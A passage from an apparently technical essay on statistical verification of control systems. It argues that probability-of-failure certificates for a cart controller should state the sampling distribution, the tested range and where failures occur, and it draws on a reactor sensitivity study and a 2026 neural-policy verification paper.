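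In the reactor study, Gauchy and colleagues altered each of seven inputs by up to 0.5. The largest effect on the temperature percentile was close to 4%, about the limit of what 1,000 runs could reliably detect. The method added several hours of computing, and it assumes that the inputs are independent and that their ranges are correct. It also covers only the family of distributions the engineer picks, so the engineer must still choose between bell curves in mass and bell curves in log-mass. Ketema and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to set the largest δ, which limits how far the inputs are altered.

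### Rewriting the 2% claim

A typical certificate for the cart would read, "With confidence 99.9999%, the controller fails with probability at most 2%." A reader can't tell what the engineer sampled. The same omission can occur in current work on learned controllers. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) verifies policies over a uniform distribution of scenarios, and "uniform" is defined only once the variables and their ranges are specified.

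Suppose that the engineer drew 684 masses, that no run failed, and that the lightest cart in the sample weighed 0.12 kg. She could write:

> The simulator drew the cart's mass 684 times, independently and uniformly in kilograms, from 0.1 to 10 kg. This distribution does not come from measurements of real carts. No other parameter varied, so there were no forbidden combinations. The controller did not fail in any run. The lightest cart tested weighed 0.12 kg, so the test gives no direct evidence about lighter carts. With 99.9999% confidence, the masses at which the controller fails cover at most 0.198 kg of the 9.9 kg range. If those masses all lie at the light end, the failure probability could be as high as 24% if log-mass were uniformly distributed, and 67% if 1/mass were.

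The 198 grams are the original 2%, expressed as a length on the engineer's scale. If she had varied two friction coefficients as well, she would also have to state how the simulator handled impossible pairs. For the bicycle robot, the violation probability ranged from 0.26% to 7.1% depending on that rule alone.

When a test produces failures, their locations are more useful to a reader than the percentage. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* already collects every sampled scenario that breaks a requirement and retrains the policy on it, so publishing the list would take little extra work. For the K = 22 controller, the list from a large test would contain only carts between 0.10 and 0.11 kg. A customer whose lightest cart weighs 1 kg could see that none of these failures applies to her, and one who builds 0.105 kg carts would know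 not to use the controller.
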